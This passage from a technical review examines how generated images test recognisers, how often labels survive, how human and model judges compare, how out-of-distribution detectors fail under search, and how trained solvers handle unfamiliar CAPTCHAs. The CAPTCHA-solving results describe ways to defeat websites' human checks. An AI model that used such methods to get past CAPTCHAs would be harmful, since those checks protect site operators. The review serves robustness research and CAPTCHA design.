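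$$g + (1 - g)\,e = 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03$$

Out of 10,000 pictures, that makes 298 reported failures. The generator causes 200 of them, or two thirds, and the recogniser causes 98. The generator's share grows as recognisers improve. If the recogniser's true failure rate were 0.1%, the same generator would account for 95% of the reported failures.

A developer cannot measure g on random pictures and subtract it from the results of a search, because the search raises g too. Byun and colleagues had a person accept or reject the apparent failures from their search and from random codes. Dividing those counts by the number of pictures generated gives these rates:

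| Per 1,000 pictures generated | Accepted failures | Rejected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, random codes | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Handwritten digits, search | 93 | 208 |
| Clothes, random codes | 57 | 26 |
| Clothes, search | 150 | 127 |

On digits, the search made real failures about 42 times as common and false ones about 185 times as common.

### How often the label is lost

Riccio and Tonella used five testers to measure the problem. Each produced 100 pictures that started as a handwritten 5 but that a classifier no longer read as one, and another 100 from house numbers. Two paid assessors from a pool of 220 looked at each picture and either chose a digit or said it showed none. The researchers dropped the pictures on which the two disagreed. In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid pictures that people still read as a 5.

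| Tester | What it changes | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, through patches and lighting | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, through faint noise | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Code of a generator | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
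| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. Sinvad's results show that a realistic image can still produce a false report of failure. The assessors agreed on 74 of its 100 house numbers and accepted 67 as valid, but only about six of those still showed a 5. The tester had turned most of the 5s into other digits, and the classifier had correctly stopped labelling them as 5s. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because it lets the generator's internal values go outside the range seen in training, which Feature Perturbations prevents.

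These shares apply only to pictures that the classifier had already "misread", and a picture easily falls into that group if its 5 has been turned into another digit. They also come from one digit and old classifiers. In a smaller test with 20 pictures of pizza per tester, at least 83% of the valid pictures kept their label. Still, the house-number results may be too favourable, because the two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of those pictures, and the ones the researchers dropped were probably the most ambiguous.

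Automatic filters are a poor substitute for the human assessors. The study tried two, each of which rejects pictures that an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training pictures cannot rebuild well. Their results matched people's judgments of validity 78% of the time, but they accepted every pizza picture, including some that people found meaningless. They also rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, though people could read most of them. Neither filter checks whether the label is right.

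One of the two filters came from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021), which reported that three earlier testers produced many invalid pictures. These inflated the testers' coverage, a score for how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. The warning about coverage is reasonable, but the filter may have overcounted invalid pictures. On handwritten digits, it accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's pictures and 37% of DLFuzz's, while people accepted 81% and 100%.

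Better generators help with some subjects. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same genetic search on an autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion 1.5). They recruited 364 assessors and again had two assess each picture. Each cell below gives the number of apparent failures, then the number that both assessors found valid, then the number of those that also kept their label.

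| Subject | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 73, 36 | 96, 67, 42 | 87, 35, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 26, 8 | 83, 30, 15 | 95, 22, 4 |
| Small colour photographs | 39, 12, 4 | 69, 22, 5 | 87, 54, 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14, 14, 9 | 85, 71, 23 | 87, 82, 46 |
| Pizza | 25, 20, 15 | 99, 86, 44 | 73, 73, 63 |

The diffusion model did well on images of pizza and badly on images of digits. Across all five subjects, people confirmed 162 of its 429 apparent failures, or 38%. Maryam and colleagues write that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on the small photographs, but their counts are 37 and 5, so it preserved 32 more labels, or about seven times as many.

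The table shows results for a search that took large steps through the codes. On house numbers, steps a tenth of the size reduced the diffusion model's apparent failures from 95 to 66 but raised its confirmed failures from 4 to 15. A developer who chose the step size by counting apparent failures would have picked the worse setting. On most other subjects, the larger steps produced at least as many confirmed failures.

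### People, models and programs as judges

| Judge | Cost | Errors | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | Seconds to minutes per person for each picture | Disagreement on unclear pictures, and careless answers | Anything people recognise, though some subjects need specialists |
| A vision-language model | One or more model calls per picture | Missed details, and mistakes it may share with the recogniser | Almost any picture and question |
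| A program that builds the picture and its answer | Almost nothing once somebody has written it | Programming mistakes, and pictures too unclear for people to solve | Only what the program can draw |

A yes-or-no check is quick. In the study by Byun and colleagues, the person checking took 1.7 seconds per digit and 2.0 seconds per piece of clothing. Checking 1,000 digits still took about 28 minutes, longer than the search that found them. "Is this a 3?" is easier to answer than "Which digit is this?", but it may lead an unsure person to accept the suggested label.

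When a program builds a picture from the answer, as in a CAPTCHA or the car interiors of Sorokin and Friedl, the picture needs no separate labelling. People still need to try answering a sample, because one of the three cups they should count, for example, may be completely hidden behind another. The program's pictures may also look quite different from the photographs the recogniser will be given in use.

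Model judges are attractive when the number of pictures is too large for people. VLTest, the tester by Duan and colleagues, produced 148,314 apparent failures in its main experiment. At two seconds each, one person would need 82 hours to check them, and most of these checks involve comparing two pictures and two texts. They used Llama-4-Maverick as the judge instead, in two separate calls:

1. The judge sees the original picture and question, the correct answer, and the altered version. It decides whether the correct answer is still the same, has changed, or no longer exists because the input is meaningless. It does not see the recogniser's answer, which could otherwise influence it.
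2. The judge then sees the recogniser's answer and decides whether it is correct.

Of the apparent failures, 81.7% were confirmed as real. In 14.8%, the alterations had changed the correct answer. Another 2.1% were invalid or left the judge undecided, and in 1.4% the recogniser had given a correct answer, such as a synonym, that was missing from the reference list. The confirmed share was highest, at 86% to 92%, when only the picture was altered. It was 75% to 83% when both the picture and the text were altered, because two edits that are harmless separately can change the correct answer when combined.

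To check the judge, nine graduate students labelled a sample of the confirmed failures. Two students labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The students judged 88.8% to 94.6% of the sample to be real, depending on the group. The judge had confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, so roughly 73% to 77% of them were both confirmed and real. The total share of real failures could be somewhat higher, since the judge may have rejected some real ones. The first call can also miss real failures. If an edit changes the correct answer but the recogniser still gives the old one, VLTest does not report the error, because it checks only for answers that differ from the original reference.

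### What model judges miss

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They started with 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for image generators. Gemini models supplied good answers and pictures, then made an altered version of each with a specific change, such as a cup under a table instead of on it. People reviewed every alteration. The final set has about 3,100 alterations that introduce an error and about 1,000 harmless ones, such as a paraphrase.

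A good judge should lower the scores of the first group and leave those of the second unchanged. The table shows the range across the four models and the prompts tested.

| How the judge works | Missed errors in text answers | Missed errors in pictures | Harmless picture changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one output at a time | 25–48% | 32–56% | 32–60% |
| Scores an output against a correct one | 15–22% | 22–30% | 64–70% |
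| Picks the better of two outputs | 12–23% | 18–36% | 65–89% |

Comparing two pictures catches more errors, and Khan and colleagues recommend it. But the last column shows that a judge asked to compare will usually find a difference even when nothing is wrong, so a tester that used such a judge to check labels would discard many valid pictures. Scoring one picture at a time misses more errors, and the scores sometimes barely distinguish errors from harmless changes. With the simplest prompt, Gemini's score changed for 54% of the pictures with an error and 45% of those with a harmless change.

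The judges did worst on pictures that break physical laws, such as a shadow that points towards the light. They did better on clashes of style and other incoherent scenes. Giving them more time to reason did not reliably help, and it generally made the results for pairs worse. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

These percentages are not the expected error rate for a judge that only has to decide whether a picture shows a fly, because that task is easier. The percentages matter more for testers that change counts, colours and positions, as many of the newer ones do. Gemini had the fewest misses on pictures in most settings, but Gemini models also made the pictures and the alterations, so the experiment cannot separate skill from familiarity.

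### When the judge and the recogniser make the same mistakes

A judge's errors can raise or lower the reported failure rate. Suppose a recogniser misreads 100 of 1,000 valid pictures, and the judge mislabels 40. If the recogniser reads all 40 correctly, the tester reports 140 failures. If the judge instead makes the same mistake as the recogniser on all 40, the tester reports only 60, and the missing failures are on pictures that are hard for both models.

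People who check only the reported failures can catch the 40 extra ones in the first case but not the 40 missing ones in the second. To find missing failures, they also need to label a sample of the pictures that the recogniser supposedly passed.

Training makes the problem worse, because the tester gets no reward for a failure that the judge misses and so learns to search for other kinds of failure. Jain and colleagues trained their tester with a judge from the same model family as the recognisers, but for their final results they used a Gemini model as the judge, which agreed with people on about three in four failures.

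Duan and colleagues took several steps that should make their checks less likely to repeat the recognisers' errors. Their judge belongs to a different family from all eight recognisers, and it starts from a known correct answer, so it has an easier task than the recogniser. They also chose an image filter that does not share its vision component with the models under test. However, models from different companies may have learned from similar pictures. Counting how often the judge and the recogniser are both wrong on pictures that people have labelled would be better evidence of independence.

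### Separating the recogniser's errors from the generator's

Even a perfect judge can show only that the recogniser gave a wrong answer. Developers need a comparison to find out whether traces left by the image generator caused the error.

The most direct check is to run the recogniser on real photographs that fit the same description as the generated picture. Wiles and colleagues did this to check that flowers also cause errors in images Imagen did not generate. If the recogniser misreads a correctly labelled photograph, the image generator did not cause that error. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the photograph may differ from the generated picture in lighting, framing or background, and any of these could have caused the original error. For rare scenes, there may be too few photographs to measure a low failure rate.

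A developer can test the recogniser on as many pictures as needed from a second generator. If the recogniser fails on pictures from both generators, a peculiarity of one is unlikely to be the cause. But generators are often trained on similar collections of photographs, so both may produce pictures of the same wrong thing, and their agreement does not establish that the label is right. If the recogniser fails only on pictures from one generator, the developer still does not know whether those pictures contain artefacts or whether the other generator does not produce the difficult cases.

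The third comparison uses ordinary pictures from the same generator. VLTest edits photographs with a VQGAN, a model that converts a picture into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each standing for one of 8,192 reusable visual pieces, and then rebuilds the picture from them. Rebuilding alone can alter colours, counts or lettering. Duan and colleagues therefore first rebuild each photograph unedited, and use it only if the correct answer still holds and the recogniser still gives it. Between 61% and 84% of the photographs passed, depending on the task and model. Some of the rest failed because the recogniser could not answer the question, so the failure rate does not measure the effect of rebuilding.

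When VLTest changes both the picture and the question, it compares four versions: the rebuilt original, one with only the picture edited, one with only the question edited, and one with both edited. It attributes the failure to the combination only if the recogniser gets the first three right and the last one wrong, and the judge confirms that the correct answer is the same for all four. This procedure rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. Commercial models can give different answers to the same input, so the researchers repeated each call to them five times and counted a failure only if at least three answers were wrong.

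An unedited control rules out, as the cause of a failure, traces that appear in all of the generator's pictures, but not those that appear only after an edit. Swapping the codes for a patch of grass may leave an odd texture that the rebuilt original lacks, and the recogniser may be reacting to that texture. The four versions also don't show how the two edits work together. Where the recogniser's scores were available, adding up the separate effects of the edits predicted most of the joint failures, and only 16.5% required an interaction between the picture and the text.

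## How far and how quickly recognition fails on unfamiliar images

A recogniser can fail quickly in three senses: a small change in the scene causes an error, a tester finds an error within a few attempts, or a tester needs little computation to adapt to the recogniser. These do not always occur together, and a single experiment rarely measures all three.

### How small a change causes an error

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, turned and moved familiar objects until a recogniser misidentified them. They used a 3D renderer, a program that calculates what an object would look like from a given position and in given light. Unlike a learned model, a renderer follows fixed rules of geometry, so it cannot draw a fire engine when a tester asks for a school bus. It can, however, draw the bus from an angle at which nobody would recognise it.

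*Strike (with) a Pose* tested image recognition on the 30 best of about 100 purchased 3D models of things found in traffic, including a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light. The main recogniser was Inception-v3, which labels 77.45% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. It scored 83.23% on ordinary views of the 30 objects, so the computer graphics did not cause its later errors. When each object was shown at random angles and positions in front of the camera, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of the pictures for the median object. It did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

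The other 97% counts random pictures whether or not people could recognise the object, so it is not a failure rate on valid inputs. Some objects were small because they were far from the camera, and the correct answers were concentrated among the closer views. According to *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), many difficult pictures show an object end-on, with its longest side pointing at the viewer. Others hide an identifying detail, such as the face of a watch, and this seems to make recognition harder for people too.

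Alcorn and colleagues started with 100 correctly recognized poses of each object. They changed one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error.

| Change | Share of random changes that caused an error | Typical smallest change that did |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Nearer or farther | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
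| Turning about the vertical axis (yaw) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Tipping forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Tilting sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.17° |

The last column gives medians, so many starting poses needed a smaller change. But the starting poses were random poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly, and many may have been close to one it misclassified. An upright bus seen from the front could probably turn more than 8° before the label changed.

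AlexNet also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These rates are limited evidence of shared mistakes, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway. Stronger evidence is that 27.7% of ResNet-50's errors had the same wrong label as Inception-v3's, out of 1,000 possible labels.

Training on the misread poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. AlexNet's error rate on new random poses of those 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other 3D models, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The classifier seems to have learned what the 30 training objects look like from every side, but little about buses or taxis in general.

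### How many attempts a tester needs

Suppose a recogniser fails on a share p of the valid pictures from some source, and the tester draws pictures from that source independently. The recogniser reads one picture correctly with probability 1 − p, and all n pictures correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the number of attempts for an even chance of a first failure:

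$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

| Failure rate p | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 |

If a recogniser becomes ten times as reliable, the tester needs about ten times as many attempts to find a failure, but the extra attempts may take very little time. When Byun and colleagues drew random digits from their generator, they processed nearly 900 pictures a second. At that speed, 139 attempts take less than a fifth of a second.

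The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and repeated attempts on the same object are not. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, rendered each object from 12 random angles. A ResNet-50 named the object correctly in 21.4% of the pictures. If the 12 views were independent, it would get at least one of them right for 94% of the objects (1 − 0.786¹²), but it did so for only 43.9%. Some objects are hard from every angle and others are easy from many, so a tester that keeps turning an easy object will need more attempts than the formula predicts and may do better to switch to another object.

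A guided search needs fewer attempts if each one is more likely to succeed, but it matters what counts as an attempt. Alcorn and colleagues compared two ways of finding a pose that Inception-v3 would give a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials and a gradient search in 92%, each with 100 steps. Their renderer could not supply gradients, so they estimated the slope for each pose number w by drawing two pictures, one on either side of the current value:

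$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{L(w + h/2) - L(w - h/2)}{h}$$

L is the loss and h is a small distance. Nine numbers described a pose, so each step took 18 pictures and 100 steps took 1,800, whereas random search used one picture per step.

Random search and the gradient search both began by choosing the best of 300 random poses. If random search succeeds 78% of the time with 400 pictures in all, and every picture has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 0.38%. With the 2,100 pictures that the gradient search used, random search would then succeed more than 99.9% of the time. This calculation is rough, because random search narrowed its range after the first 300 pictures. Still, the gradient search may have had no advantage over random search given the same number of pictures.

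The number of pictures also does not measure the time spent choosing them. In the digit experiment by Byun and colleagues, the search needed far fewer pictures than random sampling but took about seven times as long to find each valid failure.

A tester that trains on the recogniser's mistakes pays most of its cost in advance. If adapting takes time A and cuts the time per failure from c₀ to c₁, it saves time overall once the tester has found more than

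$$k = \frac{A}{c_0 - c_1}$$

failures. With invented figures, an hour of training that cuts the time from 4 seconds to 0.4 pays for itself after 1,000 failures. The training can be short, as in the 40 gradient steps that Dunn and colleagues needed for ImageNet, although nobody checked the labels of those pictures.

### Accuracy without a tester

Recognisers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar photographs that nobody has searched for, and a tester's results need comparing with that loss. ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, is the mildest case. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and they could predict a model's new accuracy well from its old one:

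$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A model that scores 80% on the old set would score about 68.6% on the new one. Engstrom and colleagues found that bias in the choice of photographs accounts for most of this gap.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. They collected 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. On those 113, the performance of well-known classifiers dropped by 40–45%. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the classifiers saw whole cluttered scenes instead of just the object, so they may sometimes have named something else in the picture. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as largely centred and unobstructed, but a picture of a centred teapot can still include a kettle, so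 clutter may explain part of the drop.

These drops are now history. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) tests newer models that match images with text, after further training with its own method:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94.60 | 90.90 | 88.12 |
| MetaCLIP | 95.75 | 92.52 | 91.25 |
| SigLIP | 96.68 | 94.09 | 88.02 |

The scores look too high to be top-1 accuracy, so they probably come from a more lenient measure and are not comparable with the 72.2% above. The gaps between the columns are more useful. These models score about three to four points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, compared with a six-point drop for the best model of 2018 when Recht and colleagues accepted a correct label anywhere in its top five. On ObjectNet, they score four to nine points lower than on ImageNet. Much of the old weakness on unusual views and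 settings seems to have gone, although ObjectNet also has fewer labels to confuse than ImageNet. Further training does not always help. After training with another method, MetaCLIP scored only 16.81 on ImageNet and 11.49 on ObjectNet.

Recent vision-language models still lose accuracy on puzzles. For *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that draws puzzles, such as counting objects or tracing paths, and works out the answers. They trained small models on 600,000 puzzles, then tested them on new puzzles of the same kinds and on out-of-distribution puzzles, which had larger grids, different rules for drawing the scene or a different appearance. The commercial models in the table had no training on these puzzles.

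| Model | Same kinds as in training | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 12.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after training | 49.9% | 23.9% |

Training raised the small model's accuracy by 38 points on the familiar kinds and by only 15 on the others. The out-of-distribution puzzles are also harder, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Claude, which wasn't trained on either set, scored 23 points lower on the out-of-distribution puzzles, close to the trained model's drop of 26. Gemini and GPT-6 Astra dropped by about 11. The commercial models attempted only 360 puzzles in each set, so the difference of about four points between Gemini and GPT-6 Astra could be chance. A website that switches to a new kind of CAPTCHA relies on a similar drop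 in solvers' accuracy.

### Why selected photographs exaggerate the loss

ImageNet-A produced by far the lowest scores of the three photograph collections, because the researchers chose its pictures for their difficulty. To select the dragonfly pictures, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded 81,413 photographs and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on them. They removed any photograph that either classifier got right in any of ten crops, or whose correct label received more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which reduced the list to 1,452, and people picked 80 clear pictures from it.

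The two classifiers score zero on such a collection by design, even though their filter had removed 89% of the original photographs. Other models' scores also depend on which classifiers were used to select the images. Suppose recognisers A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs, with 40 photographs in common. Although they are equally accurate on the original photographs, A scores 0% and B scores 60% on a test set made from A's errors, and the scores are reversed on one made from B's.

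Some of A's errors may also be near misses that a second copy of A, trained from a different random start, would get right. This was rare with ImageNet-A, on which a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. Ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. The 15% limit on confidence had removed most near misses, so the remaining errors were typical of ResNet-50s.

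Larger or differently designed models did better. ResNet-152, a larger version of the same design, scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues take such gains as evidence that better designs make recognisers more robust. That may be true, but DeiT-base would also score higher if it only made different mistakes from the two ResNet-50s used to select the photographs. All of these models are several years old, and most were trained only on ImageNet. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a collection about ten times as large raised its score to 11.41%, so the low scores are not a reliable guide to how models trained on far more data would do.

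ImageNet-A shows that recognisers share serious weaknesses on photographs that people can identify. To measure how common those weaknesses are, a developer has to draw a new sample of photographs without looking at any recogniser's outputs.

### Can a recogniser tell that an input is unfamiliar?

An error does less harm if the system detects that something is wrong and gives no answer. Low confidence gives some warning of an error. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, Inception-v3's median confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. But it also made confident mistakes at every angle and position.

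An out-of-distribution detector gives each picture a score, with higher scores for less familiar pictures. The system rejects a picture if its score is above a chosen limit. Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUC, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, tested detectors with a generator. The familiar pictures were from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of vehicles and animals, and the outliers were house numbers or faces. They trained StyleGAN2, the generator used by Merabishvili and colleagues, on each kind of outlier. They then looked for the code z whose picture g(z) had the lowest score:

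1. Draw a random code, generate its picture and record the detector's score f.
2. Change the code slightly at random and record the new score f′.
3. If f′ is lower, move to the new code. If it is higher, move there anyway with probability e^(−(f′ − f)/T).
4. Repeat for 2,000 steps and keep the picture with the lowest score found along the way.

T sets how readily the search accepts a worse picture, and Yoon and colleagues set it to 1. At that setting, the search accepts 61% of changes that raise the score by 0.5 and 14% of those that raise it by 2. Accepting some worse pictures helps the search leave an area where every small change raises the score but a better picture exists elsewhere. The search needs only the detector's scores, not its weights.

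Labels are also easier to check for a detector than for a classifier. A badly drawn house number may no longer show a 3, but it is still not a ship or a dog, so the detector should reject it.

As expected, the search found blurred and plain pictures when run on three detectors known to be weak on them. The table shows AUCs for five of the 11 stronger detectors.

| Detector | How it judges a picture | House numbers: ordinary | House numbers: after search | Faces: ordinary | Faces: after search |
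|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | Features learned without labels | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.484 |
| OE | Confidence, after training on other outliers | 0.997 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.736 |
| ATOM | Training on difficult and altered outliers | 0.996 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.771 |
| MD | Distance from familiar pictures in a classifier's features | 0.993 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.046 |
| NAE | How badly an autoencoder rebuilds the picture | 0.935 | 0.005 | 0.874 | 0.098 |

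The first four perform almost identically on ordinary house numbers, but the search reveals clear differences between them. CSI did best on the generated house numbers but came seventh of 11 on the generated faces, so no detector was reliable throughout. Some weaknesses were easy to see. MD, for example, accepted pictures with a pink or cyan tint.

Resistance to one kind of change did not protect against others. GOOD, a detector with guarantees against small pixel changes, had an AUC of 0.943 on ordinary images of house numbers. Its AUC fell to 0.565 when the search could rotate, shift, resize or slant the images by adjusting only five parameters.

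Every picture in that test is the best of 2,000 attempts, so an AUC of 0.62 after the search does not mean that the detector accepts many ordinary outliers. If a detector wrongly accepts one outlier in a thousand, 2,000 independent attempts have an 86% chance of finding at least one that it accepts. The steps of this search are not independent, but the calculation shows why a detector can look nearly perfect on a fixed collection and still fail when a tester keeps searching for its mistakes.

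Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 searches against a detector, which meant scoring ten million pictures. At the speeds they report, this would take the fastest detectors about half an hour and CSI about 74 hours, not counting the time to generate the pictures. Detectors that work differently, such as OE and CSI, could usually spot the pictures on which the other did worst. Running two of them together may help, at least until a tester searches against both at once.

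A 2023 successor aims for outliers closer to the training data. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a GAN to make pictures that look like the familiar ones but do not belong to any of their classes. To judge whether a picture belongs to a known class, they used several classifiers and measured how much these disagreed:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

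H is the entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. If one classifier is sure of "cat" and another is sure of "dog", their average prediction is evenly split and the disagreement is high. If both give "cat" and "dog" equal probability, the disagreement is zero. Training rewarded the GAN for pictures the classifiers disagreed on and penalised it for pictures that looked different from the training pictures. A second generator instead changed how a picture looked while trying to preserve its class.

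Leading detectors did consistently worse on these pictures than on the usual collections, where some had AUCs above 0.995. Detectors that did well on the generated pictures also tended to do well on the usual collections, so Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to gather separate outliers. However, they kept only generated pictures for which the disagreement among a group of classifiers fell within a chosen range. One of the leading detectors they tested also relies on a group of classifiers, so the range they chose partly determines how hard the test is for that detector.

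## New kinds of CAPTCHA set to solvers trained on old ones

A CAPTCHA program makes a new puzzle for each visitor, so a solver rarely sees the same picture twice. For a solver trained only to add up the numbers on dice, a new picture of dice is an unseen input but a known type of puzzle. The program might instead show one die and a path, and require the solver to work out which number will be on top after the die has rolled along it. This puzzle is out-of-distribution for that solver because it is a new type.

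Many experiments keep the task but take the puzzles from another source, with different fonts, drawings or backgrounds. A good score on those puzzles is weak evidence that a solver can handle new types of CAPTCHA, because the solver was already trained on the same task.

### How small losses add up

Websites usually accept only a completely correct answer. Suppose a visitor has to pick out every tile that shows a bus from a grid of nine. If a solver judges each tile with accuracy a, and its errors are independent, the chance that it solves the grid is

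$$P = a^9$$

| Accuracy per tile | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 95% | 63% |
| 85% | 23% |
| 70% | 4% |

When a solver's accuracy on single tiles drops from 95% to 85%, the share of grids it solves falls by more than 60%. A slightly unfamiliar style of picture could therefore stop a solver that still recognises most of the objects.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. At 95% accuracy per image, a solver could solve up to 95% of nine-image grids if its errors all fall in the same few grids. If no grid contains more than one error, 45% of grids contain one (9 × 5%), and the solver gets the other 55% right. The 63% calculated for independent errors lies between these limits.

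### Text CAPTCHAs from other websites

In *EnSolver* (2024), Hoang, Ousat and colleagues trained solvers to read distorted text in one design, then tested them on both the same design and others. Their program drew 10,000 training pictures, each with five to nine letters and digits behind coloured curves and dots. The tests used 1,000 more of these pictures and 1,000 from each of eight popular websites. The experiment cleanly separates familiar puzzles from unfamiliar ones, although text puzzles and the solvers of that period are now outdated.

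One solver read 73.4% of the familiar puzzles and 0.0% of the others, although it had trained on ten unlabelled pictures from each of the eight websites. A second solver, which locates each character and then names it, read 80.1% and 0.1%. The task was the same throughout, so changing the lettering and background was enough to make both solvers fail on nearly every puzzle. They may still have recognised some characters. A solver with a 50% chance of reading each character correctly would get a seven-character string right less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷).

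Hoang and colleagues wanted a solver that could recognise an unfamiliar puzzle and abstain. They trained up to ten copies of each solver from different random starts and compared their answers. The uncertainty is

$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{copies that gave the most common answer}}{\text{all copies}}$$

and the solver answers only if u is below a chosen limit. With ten copies and a limit of 0.7, at least four copies must agree.

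At that setting, the second solver made the "right decision" on 99.4% of the puzzles from other websites. But Hoang and colleagues count declining to answer an unfamiliar puzzle as right, so this figure mainly measures how well the solver avoids wrong answers. In another test, the solver could skip up to three puzzles before it had to answer, and it succeeded 0.4% of the time when every puzzle was unfamiliar.

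Abstaining helps much more when some of the puzzles are familiar. If c is the chance that the solver answers a random puzzle correctly and s is the chance that it skips, its success rate with three skips is

$$R = c\,(1 + s + s^2 + s^3)$$

When 40% of the puzzles were familiar, the abstaining solver succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% for a single copy that had to answer the first puzzle. When no puzzles are familiar, c is close to zero and more skips make little difference. A website that adds a few new designs to its old ones may therefore gain much less protection than one that replaces them all.

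The copies also make some of the same mistakes. Hoang and colleagues assume in their mathematical guarantee that each copy answers an unfamiliar puzzle with a random string, so two copies would almost never agree by chance. But when two matching answers out of six were enough for the second solver to give an answer, it answered 3.5% of the unfamiliar puzzles incorrectly.

### The same tasks from another source

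Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaMind*, trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on eight types of puzzle, including adding up dice, sliding a piece into a gap and clicking icons in order. A program generated 16,000 puzzles for training and 1,600 for testing. The model first learned to imitate correct solutions to half the training puzzles. It then practised on the other half with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for solving the puzzle, for correct intermediate steps and, on the two hardest types, for first marking the relevant parts of the picture.

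Wang and colleagues also tested it on 151 puzzles from Open CaptchaWorld, an existing collection with different pictures and styles. The table compares the results with those of two commercial models not trained on the generated puzzles.

| Solver | Puzzles from the training program | 151 puzzles from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 68.1% | 29.8% |
| Full method | 82.9% | 66.2% |
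| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8% | 23.8% |

After supervised training alone, the small model scored well above Claude on familiar puzzles but well below it on the others. The two columns have different mixes of puzzles because the 151 unfamiliar ones cover only seven of the eight types and include many rotation and sliding puzzles. Weighting the familiar results to match that mix gives 71.9% for supervised training and 85.6% for the full method. The change of source therefore lowered accuracy by about 42 points with supervised training alone and about 19 with the full method.

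Two training methods can score about the same on familiar puzzles even when they differ widely on unfamiliar ones. On rotation puzzles from the training program, supervised training scored 88% and the full method 86%. On rotation puzzles from the other source, supervised training solved 9 out of 40 and the full method solved 23. Both scored about 91% on sliding puzzles from the training program, but on those from the other source, supervised training solved 15 out of 31 and the full method solved 29.

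Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra reward for marking the relevant parts of the picture. However, they did not use that reward on rotation or sliding puzzles, where the gain was large. It may have come from reinforcement learning in general, or from the 8,000 extra puzzles that the supervised version was not trained on. A version trained by imitation on all 16,000 puzzles would help separate these explanations.

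Fifty volunteers tried to tell the generated puzzles from screenshots of real CAPTCHAs and were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The full method answered 71.0% of 100 real screenshots correctly. This test covered only the picture puzzle, not any other checks a website makes.

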